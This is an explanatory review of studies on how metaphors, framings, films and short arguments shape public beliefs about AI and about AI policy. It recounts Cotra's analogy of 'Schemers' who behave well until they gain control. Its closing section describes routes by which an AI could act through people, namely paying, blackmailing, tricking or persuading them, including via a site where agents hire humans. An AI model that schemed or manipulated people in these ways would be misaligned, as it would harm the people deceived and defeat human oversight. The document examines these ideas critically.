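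Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that Steen and colleagues had misclassified neighbourhood watch programmes, one of the five policies participants could choose. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated these programmes at 59 in 2011, leaning towards enforcement, but at 37 in 2014, leaning towards reform. Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified the programmes and pooled the fourth experiment with a new one. In the pooled data, 34.0% of participants chose enforcement after "beast" and 29.6% after "virus". Under the old classification, enforcement was the more common choice after "virus" in the same data. Although a survey supports the new classification, the effect is fragile because its direction depends on how one answer is classified.

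They then ran a cleaner test that offered only two policies, more street patrols or better education. The table compares the share of people who favoured enforcement in this test with the earlier results.

| Experiment | People | After "beast" | After "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, metaphor in several phrases | 485 | 74% | 56% |
| 2011, metaphor in one word | 253 | 71% | 54% |
| 2011, word used only in a separate synonym task | 236 | 64% | 65% |
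| 2014, Steen and colleagues' largest | 1,026 | 53% | 55% |
| 2015, choice of two policies | 521 | 61% | 53% |

The 1,026 people include a third group who read the word "problem", and 56% of that group put an enforcement policy first. In the two-policy test, the metaphor made a difference of about 8 percentage points, while the gap between Democrats and Republicans was 22 points. Thibodeau and Boroditsky had written in 2011 that a single metaphor could shift opinion by more than the gap between the parties.

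*A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (Christmann and Göhring, 2016) did little to settle the matter. Christmann and Göhring tested 115 people and reported a successful replication, but they had excluded the quarter of participants whose answers mixed enforcement and reform equally. When they counted those answers as the original study had, the difference was no longer statistically significant. A single metaphor probably has some effect on what people recommend, but a much smaller one than was reported in 2011.

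### Human-like wording about AI

Critics of describing AI in human terms usually assume that such language changes what people believe. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* with 815 Americans paid to take part online. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of material.

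For 718 of them, the material was neutral explanatory articles about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to watch or buy. The researchers edited each set of articles into two versions with the same content but different wording. Where one version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

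Hou and colleagues compared the groups using Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the results are under one hypothesis than under another. A factor of 5 in favour of no effect means that people's answers were five times as probable if the wording made no difference as if it did. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that an effect is absent or negligible. The figure depends on how large an effect the researchers would expect if there were one, so they repeated the analysis assuming smaller and larger effects and got broadly the same results.

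The study measured 13 outcomes, including who is to blame when AI does harm, whether people might lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, and whether it is good for society. For 12 of these, the evidence favoured no difference between human-like and plain wording. The result was inconclusive for the other, whether AI will be as good as human teachers. There was weak evidence of an effect on that question among readers of the language-model articles, but with so many comparisons it could easily be due to chance.

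The other 97 people read unedited excerpts about catastrophic risks from AI, including a comparison with the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they had a worse view of AI's effect on society (a Bayes factor of 147,324 in favour of a change) and less confidence in safety testing (a factor of 37). The result was inconclusive for their views on whether people might lose control of AI, the danger most relevant to superintelligence. Their views on jobs and on the responsibility of users and developers probably did not change.

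The figure of 147,324 indicates very strong evidence of a shift, but it does not measure how large the shift was. This part of the study also had no comparison group. Participants answered different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, and everyone received them in the same order, so the questions may account for some of the apparent loss of confidence. This does not affect the comparison of wordings, because both groups answered the same questions in the same order.

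### Machines, tools and companions

Telling people what AI is can have more effect than changing the wording. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, made three videos of less than five minutes each. The first presented language models as machines and explained how they produce text. The second presented them as tools and described the tasks they suit, and the third presented them as companions with intentions. In November 2024 the researchers randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge to watch one of the videos or none. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired.

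People who had watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, against 2.40 for everyone else. They gave higher ratings for thinking and memory (5.00 against 4.47) and for emotional capacities (2.15 against 1.62). Every group rated bodily capacities such as tiredness near the bottom of the scale. The difference between viewers and everyone else remained after the researchers removed five capacities that the video had mentioned. A second study of 604 people nine months later produced the same pattern.

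The effect is clear but modest, since even viewers of the companion video mostly denied that language models have feelings. Trust in the models' output was highest after the tool video, at 4.77, and lowest after the companion video, at 4.31. Praising AI as a useful tool may therefore carry a greater risk of misplaced trust than describing it as human-like.

These results are compatible with those of Hou and colleagues, who changed the phrasing but kept the content fixed, whereas Chen and colleagues changed what the narrator claimed about the technology. Chen and colleagues also asked whether the technology has a mind, while Hou and colleagues mostly asked about jobs, blame and social effects. Someone can come to think that a chatbot has more of a mind without changing their view of whether it will replace teachers.

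### Short arguments about catastrophe

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans in all. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or a severe loss of human power. They then read one short argument, rated how compelling it was and gave a new estimate.

In the first poll, each argument came with counterarguments underneath. Afterwards 21 people had lowered their estimates, 7 had raised them and 12 had not changed them, although many of those who lowered them called the argument fairly compelling. The main poll of 500 people left out the counterarguments. In that poll, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% gave the same answer, and the average rose by only about 1.3%. The reversal is suggestive at best, because the first poll was small and the researchers changed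 the design between polls instead of randomly assigning people to see counterarguments or not.

The most awkward result was that participants rated a dummy argument the third most compelling of the eleven. The researchers introduced it as a reason why AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. It was the third worst at raising estimates, however, so the estimates may have tracked the quality of the arguments a little better than the ratings did. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

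People gave lower estimates when they chose from buttons, which included "less than 1%", than when they used a slider. They changed their answers more often with the slider, perhaps because it is hard to hit the same number twice. An appeal to expert opinion raised estimates the least. A reader of the post suggested that this argument mentioned a 5% chance of extinction as an example, and that people whose own figure was higher moved towards it. Many people could have done so, since the average first estimate was 24%.

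Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, reports a much larger effect. One of the four short texts in Wilson's pilot study retells an analogy by Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher. An eight-year-old inherits a company worth $1 trillion and, with no trusted adult to help, must hire someone to run it and manage the money. Some candidates are "Saints", who truly want to help. Others are "Sycophants", who will do whatever pleases the child in the short term, or "Schemers", who will behave well until they have enough control to pursue their own plans. All of them can do well in an interview the child designs, and by the time the child is old enough to notice a mistake, it may be too late to undo it.

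The child stands for the people who train a superintelligence, and the interviews stand for training, which rewards behaviour that people approve of. The chess comparison only assumes that the two sides want opposite things, but Cotra's story explains how people could choose a system with harmful aims while trying to choose a helpful one. The child, however, can judge the candidates only from outside, while developers can test copies of an AI and examine some of its internal workings. The candidates' characters are also already formed, whereas training helps form an AI's aims.

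Wilson recruited 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and relatives, and gave each person one text. After reading Cotra's analogy, 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% said they had become moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. About 25 people read each text, so the 52% is 13 people, and sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about a third to 70%. Wilson did not measure concern beforehand or include a control group that read something unrelated, so the results rest on people's own reports of how a text had changed them.

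Across all four texts, 79% of readers reported more concern. A story about gradual loss of control scored highest on average and an explanation of how AI systems take goals literally scored lowest, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Cohen's *f*, which measures how much the scores for the four texts differed from one another, was 0.228. Wilson also treats this as evidence of a moderate shift in concern, but it doesn't measure how much readers' concern changed.

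### An hour with a speaker

For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. The researchers could match surveys from before and after the event for 89 of the roughly 180 people present.

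In the survey, 89 people chose from seven ranges to estimate how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent, severe loss of human power if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. They answered twice, and the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The table shows how the change varied with how much people said they already knew about the subject. It leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it.

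| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Kestin and Soares calculate that this balance of upward and downward moves is 3,734 times more probable if people tended to move up than if both directions were equally likely. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but the calculation can't establish what caused the change. The study had no comparison group that spent the same hour at a different talk. People who had just listened to Soares may have felt some pressure to agree with him, though the survey was anonymous. Another 40 people completed only the first survey, and if the unconvinced were more likely to skip the second, the results from people who completed both overstate the effect. The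 speaker and the moderator also wrote the study, although they acknowledge most of these problems.

The audience was already unusual before the talk. Its average estimate was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 that did not assume companies would proceed unimpeded. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority had little room to rise, and went from 93% before the talk to 96% after it. The results are better evidence about people who would come to hear Soares than about lay audiences in general.

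### A friendly robot on film

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues tested the effect of a whole film and whether it lasted. They randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two feature films from 2012. *Robot & Frank* is about an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia who befriends his robot carer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which doesn't involve robots, is about a man who says he has built a time machine. The students answered questions straight after the film and again about two weeks later.

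Students who had watched *Robot & Frank* said they had a clearer idea of how human-shaped robots could help elderly people. They scored one point higher than the comparison group on a five-point scale, and the gap was still 0.97 two weeks later. Yet they were no more willing overall to use such a robot. Students who felt clearer about the robots also tended to feel that the robots fitted their own lives, and those who felt this were more willing to use one. Appel and colleagues describe this as an indirect effect of the film, but they randomly assigned only the film, so the links between clarity, fit and willingness could reflect existing differences between the students.

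The study's main weakness is how it measured clarity. Students rated statements such as "I could name several chores in which service robots could support elderly people", but nobody asked them to name any. The robot in the film is also far more capable than the care robots of 2012, so a viewer could gain a very clear idea of a machine that did not exist. A study of one gentle film also cannot show how *The Terminator* affects its audience. Appel and colleagues accept that a story in which technology punishes human arrogance might have a more negative effect.

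### Messages tested for campaigns

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages, three for each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similar catastrophe, came last overall.

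This method ranks messages against one another but does not measure whether any of them changed a belief. A message can come last of six and still worry people, or come first because it repeats what they already think. Three messages per theme is also a small sample. One unpopular line about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero, the midpoint.

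Trippenbach and colleagues want the public to demand regulation of AI. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, and the others for Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They say they took up the cause because of early warnings of mortal danger, so they have no obvious reason to want such warnings to rank last, which makes the ranking more believable. They attribute the low ranking to people's reluctance to think about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth and the lack of anything in their lives to compare with an AI takeover. The message test was not designed to check any of these explanations.

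Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) summarises two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about each part of a message as they hear it. Engagious wanted to find a persuasive case for AI safety rules, and held separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The summary does not identify the funder or give the number of participants.

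The first round's script cited warnings from Elon Musk, OpenAI head Sam Altman and Anthropic head Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious concludes that a real event made catastrophic risks plausible, which the executives' warnings had not done.

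That conclusion is credible but uncertain, because other things also changed. The second script replaced the argument that AI makes people stupid with the argument that it is dehumanising. It also acknowledged that the dangers sound like Hollywood. Participants then mentioned *2001*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot* and episodes of *Star Trek*. They may have used films to make sense of a real event, but the script had already prompted them to.

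### Why the results differ

The size of the effect depends partly on how much the researchers changed. Steen and colleagues replaced one word and Hou and colleagues edited phrases throughout a text, and both found little or no effect. In both studies, people's opinions did shift after they read about a frightening subject, whether crime or AI catastrophe. A text's content seems to matter more than how human its vocabulary is. But these experiments cannot rule out a gradual effect from years of hearing that chatbots "think" and "hallucinate".

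Much of the gap between the AI Impacts and Wilson results probably comes from how each measured change. AI Impacts asked people for a number twice, and 65% gave the same number both times. Wilson asked people how a text had changed their concern, and 79% reported an increase. People who have just read a warning may say they are more concerned out of politeness, or because the subject is on their mind, without changing their estimate of the danger. Neither method is wrong, but the same group of readers could produce both figures.

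Counterarguments seem to have had opposite effects in two of the studies. Estimates fell when AI Impacts printed objections under its arguments, but rose at Harvard, where Kestin raised objections aloud. One likely reason is that Soares could answer Kestin's objections. A reader of the AI Impacts post proposed adding a reply after each counterargument, to test whether people were reacting to the objections themselves or merely to the fact that they existed. The Harvard audience had also chosen to attend a talk on the danger, whereas most of the AI Impacts participants had probably given it little thought.

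Prior knowledge also matters. At Harvard, people who knew little moved most, and self-described experts did not move up at all, perhaps because the arguments were new to the first group and familiar to the second. The Hugging Face story may also have worked in the focus groups because it was new to participants. A talk that strongly affects newcomers may have no effect on officials who have already heard the case several times.

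Only Appel and colleagues questioned the same people again after a delay. Every other result here comes from people who had just finished reading, watching or listening. A change in belief that disappears by the following week would be of little use to a teacher or a campaigner, and most of these studies could not have distinguished it from a lasting one.

### Worry and accuracy

Most of these studies measured worry or something close to it, such as an estimate of the chance of disaster or support for regulation. An explanation of AI should also make people's beliefs more accurate. Worry and accuracy can rise together. Someone who learns that AI agents broke into a company's servers knows something true and may reasonably worry more. But a false story could worry them just as much, and someone who had imagined robot armies might become calmer as they became better informed.

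Accuracy is hard to measure when nobody knows the right answer. The Harvard audience's move from 50.5% to 56.9% brought it closer to the truth only if the real risk is high, and experts disagree about that. It also took the audience further from the average answer of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Those researchers may have been wrong, and AI has advanced a lot since they answered, so the comparison can't show whether the audience became more accurate.

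Confidence doesn't show that people have learned something either. After about an hour, the Harvard newcomers' confidence in their estimates had risen by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. In Chen and colleagues' first study, people who watched any of the videos were more confident in their ratings of AI's mental capacities than people who watched none, though the two groups' average ratings were about the same. The students who saw *Robot & Frank* felt that they understood care robots, but nobody tested whether they did.

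Stories can also teach false facts. Appel and colleagues cite several experiments in which people read fiction containing correct and incorrect information and then used both in a quiz about the real world. Rapp and colleagues found in 2014 that readers also did this with fantastic stories, but less than with realistic ones. Readers may therefore pick up more of an author's mistakes from a realistic scenario about AI than from a space adventure.

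Chen and colleagues came closest to testing accuracy in their second study. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. Some of Theta's answers were wrong and some contradicted themselves. According to one answer, people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, but diving there is completely banned. People who had watched the machine video were less likely to rely on the self-contradictory answers. This gives some support to critics who want plain, mechanical descriptions of AI. But the task tested how people use a chatbot's answers, not what they believe AI systems can do.

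None of the experiments described here asked people what AI systems can currently do and checked the answers against the facts. Such a test would be fairly easy to build. Researchers could list tasks that AI systems can do, such as finding flaws in software, and tasks they cannot, such as repairing a pipe without a robot, and ask people to sort them before and after reading a text. A control group would read an unrelated text. To test beliefs about the near future, researchers could ask participants to predict what AI will do within six months, then score the predictions at the end of that period.

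The score would have to count both overestimates and underestimates of what AI can do. If AI can do six of the ten tasks on the list, a person who says yes to three of those six and to one of the other four before reading has six correct answers. After an alarming text, the same person says yes to all ten and still has six correct answers, despite now believing AI can do ten tasks instead of four. After a better explanation, the person might say yes to five of the six and none of the four, for a score of nine. In a survey that asked only whether people now thought AI more powerful, the alarming text would look more successful than the better explanation.

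## Surveys of viewers and cases from government

Researchers followed the audience in the *Robot & Frank* experiment for two weeks, but most people have been encountering stories about AI for years. Researchers study this longer exposure by asking people how much science fiction they watch and what they think of AI. Historians and journalists have also looked for cases where a story changed what a government did.

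### What watching science fiction predicts

In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again about six months later. They scored support for AI from 0 to 4, averaging answers about developing it, funding research on it and banning it. Participants also reported how often they watched science fiction, on a four-point scale from less than a few times a month to nearly every day.

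Viewing predicted almost no difference in support. In March, each step up the viewing scale was associated with 0.04 points more support. Among people who began with the same level of support, each step was associated with 0.02 points more by the autumn. Neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. Both control for total television viewing, politics, religious attendance, deference to scientists, reliance on technology, sex, age, race, education and income.

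Given the margin of error, the second figure could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.04 and 0.08, so a small effect is possible. Even at the top of that range, someone who watched nearly every day would be only about a quarter of a point more supportive than someone who rarely watched. Following technology news was more strongly associated with support, at 0.10 points per step.

Watching science fiction seemed to matter more in combination with other habits. Among people who regularly followed technology news, the predicted support score was 2.89 for science-fiction fans and 2.30 for people who didn't watch it. But among fans, those who often talked about technology with friends and family scored 1.77, against 2.65 for those who never did. Brewer and colleagues suggest that favourable news made the menacing films look exaggerated, while people who talked about technology dwelt on the menace.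 Nobody recorded the conversations, and the combinations together explained only about one more percentage point of the variation in support.

The survey also asked people what first came to mind about AI. Science fiction came up in 11% of answers, but only 35 of the 1,936 people named the Terminator or Skynet. People who mentioned a fictional machine were no more opposed to AI than anyone else.

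Watching science fiction can even be associated with enthusiasm for a technology. In February 2024, researchers asked 1,015 American adults about two technologies that do not exist, uploading human minds to computers and making other planets habitable. On a similar scale from 0 to 4, each step up in science-fiction viewing was associated with 0.31 points more support for mind uploading and 0.16 points more for making planets habitable, after similar adjustments. Yet episodes of the television series *Black Mirror* show uploaded minds being imprisoned and tortured. The researchers thought that becoming absorbed in the stories explained part of the pattern. But they scored everyone who rarely watched as not absorbed at all, so their measures of viewing and absorption were bound to be correlated.

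Other surveys have found more fear among viewers. *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of research on AI and robots in science fiction, describes a 2015 survey of 1,541 Americans by Liang and Lee. People who watched more science fiction were moderately more afraid of autonomous robots and AI, even after the researchers adjusted for demographic differences. Brewer and colleagues measured support rather than fear, and a person can fear a technology and still want the government to fund research on it.

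### Killer robots

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and opponents of the ban accuse the campaigners of using films to scare the public. Both sides assume that the films do scare people. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this assumption in 2013 with a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, as they describe on the political science site Good Authority.

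Calling the weapons "killer robots" made no significant difference to people's opinions. Young and Carpenter also asked everyone which popular films and series they had seen from a list. Half the sample answered this before the questions about weapons, so that they had films in mind, and half answered it afterwards. The reminder had no significant effect on opinions across the whole sample.

People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and Young and Carpenter's reminder strengthened their opposition. Pintér adds that viewers of frightening series such as *The Terminator* were more likely to object than viewers of hopeful ones such as *Star Trek*. The reminder is the better evidence because Young and Carpenter controlled who received it. Its effect shows that fans connect the films with the weapons, but not that the films gave them their opinion.

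When people explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical objections to letting machines decide whom to kill. Young and Carpenter conclude that the public's opposition comes mainly from legitimate fears about the weapons themselves. That is plausible, although people do not always know what has influenced them.

### Bad futures are easier to picture

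Films might limit what people can imagine without changing their opinions. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students of non-technical subjects in Budapest, half before ChatGPT appeared and half about two years after. The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, and separately asked what the student expected to happen.

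The students described bad futures easily and in detail, often drawing on *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. Their descriptions of good futures were mostly short and close to the present, with smart homes and robots that wash the dishes. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap". Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction unprompted. Eight said it had not influenced them, though seven of those eight had mentioned it.

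Few students saw the films as forecasts. Six called science fiction entirely unrealistic and two called it highly realistic, but most thought it contained some truth and greatly exaggerated it. They tended to think the worst outcomes were 100 to 200 years away, so a film can make a danger vivid without making it seem near. Students interviewed later relied less on films and more on their own experience of chatbots, and they talked more about misinformation and lost jobs.

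The interviews cannot show that science fiction caused the gap, because disasters may be easier to describe than contentment even without films. One student said that a future in which everyone is satisfied offers less of a story. Sixty students in one city are also a narrow sample, though they fit the definition of a lay audience well.

### Why a correlation cannot settle the matter

If science fiction fans fear AI more than other people do, the films may have frightened them, or people who already fear powerful machines may enjoy films about them. Something else, such as a general interest in technology or a gloomy temperament, could also cause both the viewing and the fear. Researchers can adjust only for traits they have measured, such as age or education. Questioning the same people twice, as Brewer and colleagues did, helps to separate earlier opinions from later ones, but it does not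 account for an unmeasured trait that affects both viewing and the change in opinion.

A weak correlation doesn't show that films are harmless. "Science fiction" includes both Skynet and the kindly android Data from *Star Trek*, and their effects could cancel out. Six months is also a short time to look for change, since someone who saw *The Terminator* in 1984 would already have had any resulting worry at the first interview.

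These surveys also depend on comparing heavy viewers with light ones. One of the Budapest students said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." If a story has spread this way through jokes and conversation, heavy and light viewers may share the same fear. The correlation between viewing and fear would then be close to zero even if the film had influenced everyone.

Pintér, who also co-wrote the Budapest study, concludes that science fiction's influence on lay people depends strongly on context. Much of the research in the review consists of surveys, interviews and media analyses. Pintér found few experiments and no long-term studies. One of the more informative projects, by Hughes and Kitzinger in 2008, used 20 British focus groups and 45 follow-up interviews about technologies such as genetically modified crops. Participants often mentioned science fiction, but mostly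 as a joke, a criticism or a quick way to illustrate a point.

### *WarGames* and a directive on computer security

A film that has little effect on the average viewer may still matter if a president sees it. In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to MEL Magazine's *Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies*, Reagan brought up the film at a meeting with cabinet members and congressmen on 8 June 1983. None of them had seen it, so he told them the plot.

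*WarGames and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (2016), by the journalist Fred Kaplan, recounts what followed. Reagan asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey returned a week later and said the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. Fifteen months of memos, studies and working groups led to NSDD-145, a directive Reagan signed on 17 September 1984. Cold War Daily's *NSDD-145* (2016) describes it as the first White House policy directive on hacking.

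The directive's main author was Donald Latham, a former analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Kaplan (2016) reports that Latham was by then the Pentagon's liaison to the agency, and that Vessey had passed Reagan's question to him. The directive put the NSA in charge of securing all the country's computer networks, including those of businesses and private citizens. Jack Brooks, a Democratic congressman from Texas, objected to giving this role to an agency legally barred from spying on Americans, and Congress passed his bill to override the directive.

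Officials were also tightening control of information for other reasons. Physics Today describes NSDD-145 as one of two directives that made it easier for the government to keep sensitive material secret. Both came during a dispute over unclassified research that began in 1982 or earlier.

There is good evidence that the film prompted Reagan's question and that the question set off a review. The evidence is weaker that there would have been no directive without the film, because Latham and the NSA already knew about the problem. The film accounts for very little of the directive's content. *WarGames* also features a military computer that learns and can launch missiles by itself, but Reagan asked about the break-in, and the directive dealt with protecting computers and communications from people.

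### *Mission: Impossible* and an executive order

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. The Associated Press reported that he had recently watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, who watched it with him, said that if Biden had not been worried about AI already, the film gave him "plenty more to worry about".

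Reed's remark implies that Biden was already worried. The same report, carried by Fortune (2023), describes months of meetings before the order. Biden's science advisers discussed AI at two meetings, his cabinet discussed it at two more, and he questioned technology executives and campaigners several times. He had also seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and heard software imitate a voice from a three-second recording.

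Two days later, another article in Fortune said that the Entity "helped inspire" the order. In *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated*, Drezner collected similar headlines from six other outlets, including one suggesting that Biden started taking AI seriously only after the film. None of those articles added any information about the order to the original report. Drezner, who teaches a course that covers popular culture's influence on policy, calls the film's role "modest at best" and suspects that the fakes impressed Biden more.

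Reed did not identify any part of the order that came from the film. The claim that the film inspired the order is much weaker than the claim about Reagan, who at least asked a question that his officials spent months answering. The film may have strengthened a worry Biden already had.

### Vance's unease and the administration's policy

The influence of a written scenario is even harder to trace. In May 2025, the columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, for *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). Douthat began by asking how fast the AI revolution was really happening and when Skynet would be fully operational. Days later, he interviewed Vice President JD Vance in Rome. The scenario was clearly circulating in the political press, but that alone does not show that it changed a decision.

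Vance has since expressed unease about AI. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) reports remarks he made on a Christian podcast when asked about the end times. He was concerned about certain uses of AI and about treating it as a person, whereas the scenario is about an AI that deceives its makers.

Axios also points out that Vance's tone differs from that of the Trump administration, which has pushed for deregulation and more data centres. Crediting *AI 2027* with influence would require finding a policy that changed because of it, and Vance's unease is weak evidence of such a change because the administration is keen to build faster.

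### Analogies that choose the rules

A single comparison is more likely to sway a judge or regulator than a whole film is, because the comparison can determine which existing rules apply. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a review by Matthijs Maas, sorts 55 AI metaphors into five groups.

| What the comparison describes | Example | What it draws attention to |
|---|---|---|
| What AI is | A black box | Decisions that nobody can explain |
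| How it works | An evolutionary process | Unexpected or perverse solutions |
| How people relate to it | An animal | Who is responsible for harm |
| What people use it for | A strategic asset, like nuclear weapons | Races between countries |
| Its side effects | A pollutant | The quality of online information |

Maas argues that comparisons can shape policy at five stages.

1. **Invention.** Soviet philosophers in the 1950s rejected the analogy between people and machines, so researchers there came to treat computers as "tools to think with". The United States later spent $1 billion on a programme to build "machines that think".
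2. **Research on effects.** Comparing computer code to legal text encouraged legal scholars to study what code does to society.
3. **The political agenda.** Descriptions of horrific injuries helped campaigns to ban landmines and blinding lasers, but a similar approach has worked less well against "killer robots".
4. **The choice of policy.** Calling AI a product suggests that product-safety law will be enough. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* explains that this can hide dangers that arise during development, and violations of rights that do not look like harm to a consumer.
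5. **Legislation and court cases.** Judges often decide new cases by likening them to old ones.

The last stage gives the clearest example of two analogies leading to different rules. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 American law, generally protects online services from liability for what other people post. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a user that a named person has committed fraud. If a court likens the chatbot to a search engine, which points to what others have written, the company may be protected. If the court decides the chatbot created the statement, the company counts as an "information content provider" and can be liable. Maas notes that this second reading would make many chatbots much less profitable, since language models often state falsehoods.

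Gentner and Smith's account of analogy helps show where the comparison between chatbots and search engines fails. A search engine's legal protection depends on somebody else having written the words. That relation holds fairly well when a chatbot quotes a web page, but not when it composes an accusation that appears on no page. A court could reasonably treat the two cases differently even though the same program produced both answers.

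Technical facts can also help decide between analogies. People suing the makers of image generators called the programs "collage tools" that store compressed copies of the pictures used in training. Critics of that description replied that the programs keep no such copies, and suggested comparing them to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting. Engineers can investigate what a program stores.

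Maas has collected plausible cases but has not measured how often an analogy changed an outcome. In one case, the American military called the internet "cyberspace", a domain of war like land or sea, which may have helped lead to the creation of US Cyber Command. But the growing number of attacks on computers would have been a reason to create the command whatever the military called the internet. Maas also cites the 2011 crime-metaphor experiment, whose effect shrank in later tests.

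### The Terminator complaint

Campaigners on AI risk have long complained that pictures of the Terminator make their concerns easy to dismiss. Emilia Javorsky objects that the film gave people the wrong idea of a malevolent machine. These problems are separate because a reader could understand the danger correctly and still dismiss it for sounding like a film.

There is some evidence that people use films in this way. In the debate over autonomous weapons, opponents of a ban accused campaigners of spreading fears from popular culture. In 2010 Jenny Kitzinger, who had interviewed scientists and policymakers, called such arguments a "sci-fi alibi", according to Pintér. Blaming films let experts dismiss public worries about a technology without answering them. Vicsek and Pinter warn that real concerns about AI may lose credibility because they resemble a familiar plot.

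It is less clear whether the pictures have this effect on ordinary readers. Brewer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people read about AI as either a benefit or a danger and saw either friendly images or menacing ones, including Skynet and Ultron. Support for AI was lowest among those who read about danger and saw menacing images. So the images did not seem to stop the warning from working, although someone can dislike AI in general and still think a takeover is absurd.

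The Future of Life Institute, where Javorsky works, has responded by backing a scriptwriting contest for television dramas in which AI is used fairly, according to Scientific American. The winning entry in the first contest is set in a town where AI serves everyone equally, and its plot begins with a murder.

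## How AI can act through people

People who hear warnings about superintelligence often ask how something on a computer could affect anybody in the physical world. On their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* that being on an internet-connected computer "isn't much of a limitation". An AI with internet access can do whatever a remote worker or a hacker can do from a desk. It can get people to do the rest by paying, blackmailing, tricking or asking them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison.

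The comparison with an imprisoned crime boss shows that someone can give orders without being present. It leaves out that the boss usually acquired money, loyal subordinates and a frightening reputation before the arrest. A newly built AI would have to acquire all of these.

Yudkowsky and Soares also mention that hundreds of people turned up for a nonexistent Halloween parade because of a language model, although the model was not trying to gather a crowd. So people will act on information from software, at least when doing so is as easy as going to a parade.

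A route is a chain of steps by which software affects the physical world. Some routes use robots or laboratory equipment. The four described here rely on people, who act because an AI pays them, persuades them, has won their affection or has been given authority by an organisation.

### Paying people

The website RentAHuman lets AI agents hire people for jobs that software cannot do. Software engineer Alexander Liteplo and co-founder Patricia Tani launched it in early February 2026, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026).

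1. An agent or its owner posts a task, with a location, a budget and the proof required.
2. People apply, and the agent or its owner chooses one.
3. The worker does the job and sends the proof, such as a photograph.
4. The client approves the work, and the site releases the payment.

Semafor describes an agent that was helping to run a convention, noticed that the beer was running low, and paid someone to deliver more. The whole process seems to have worked.

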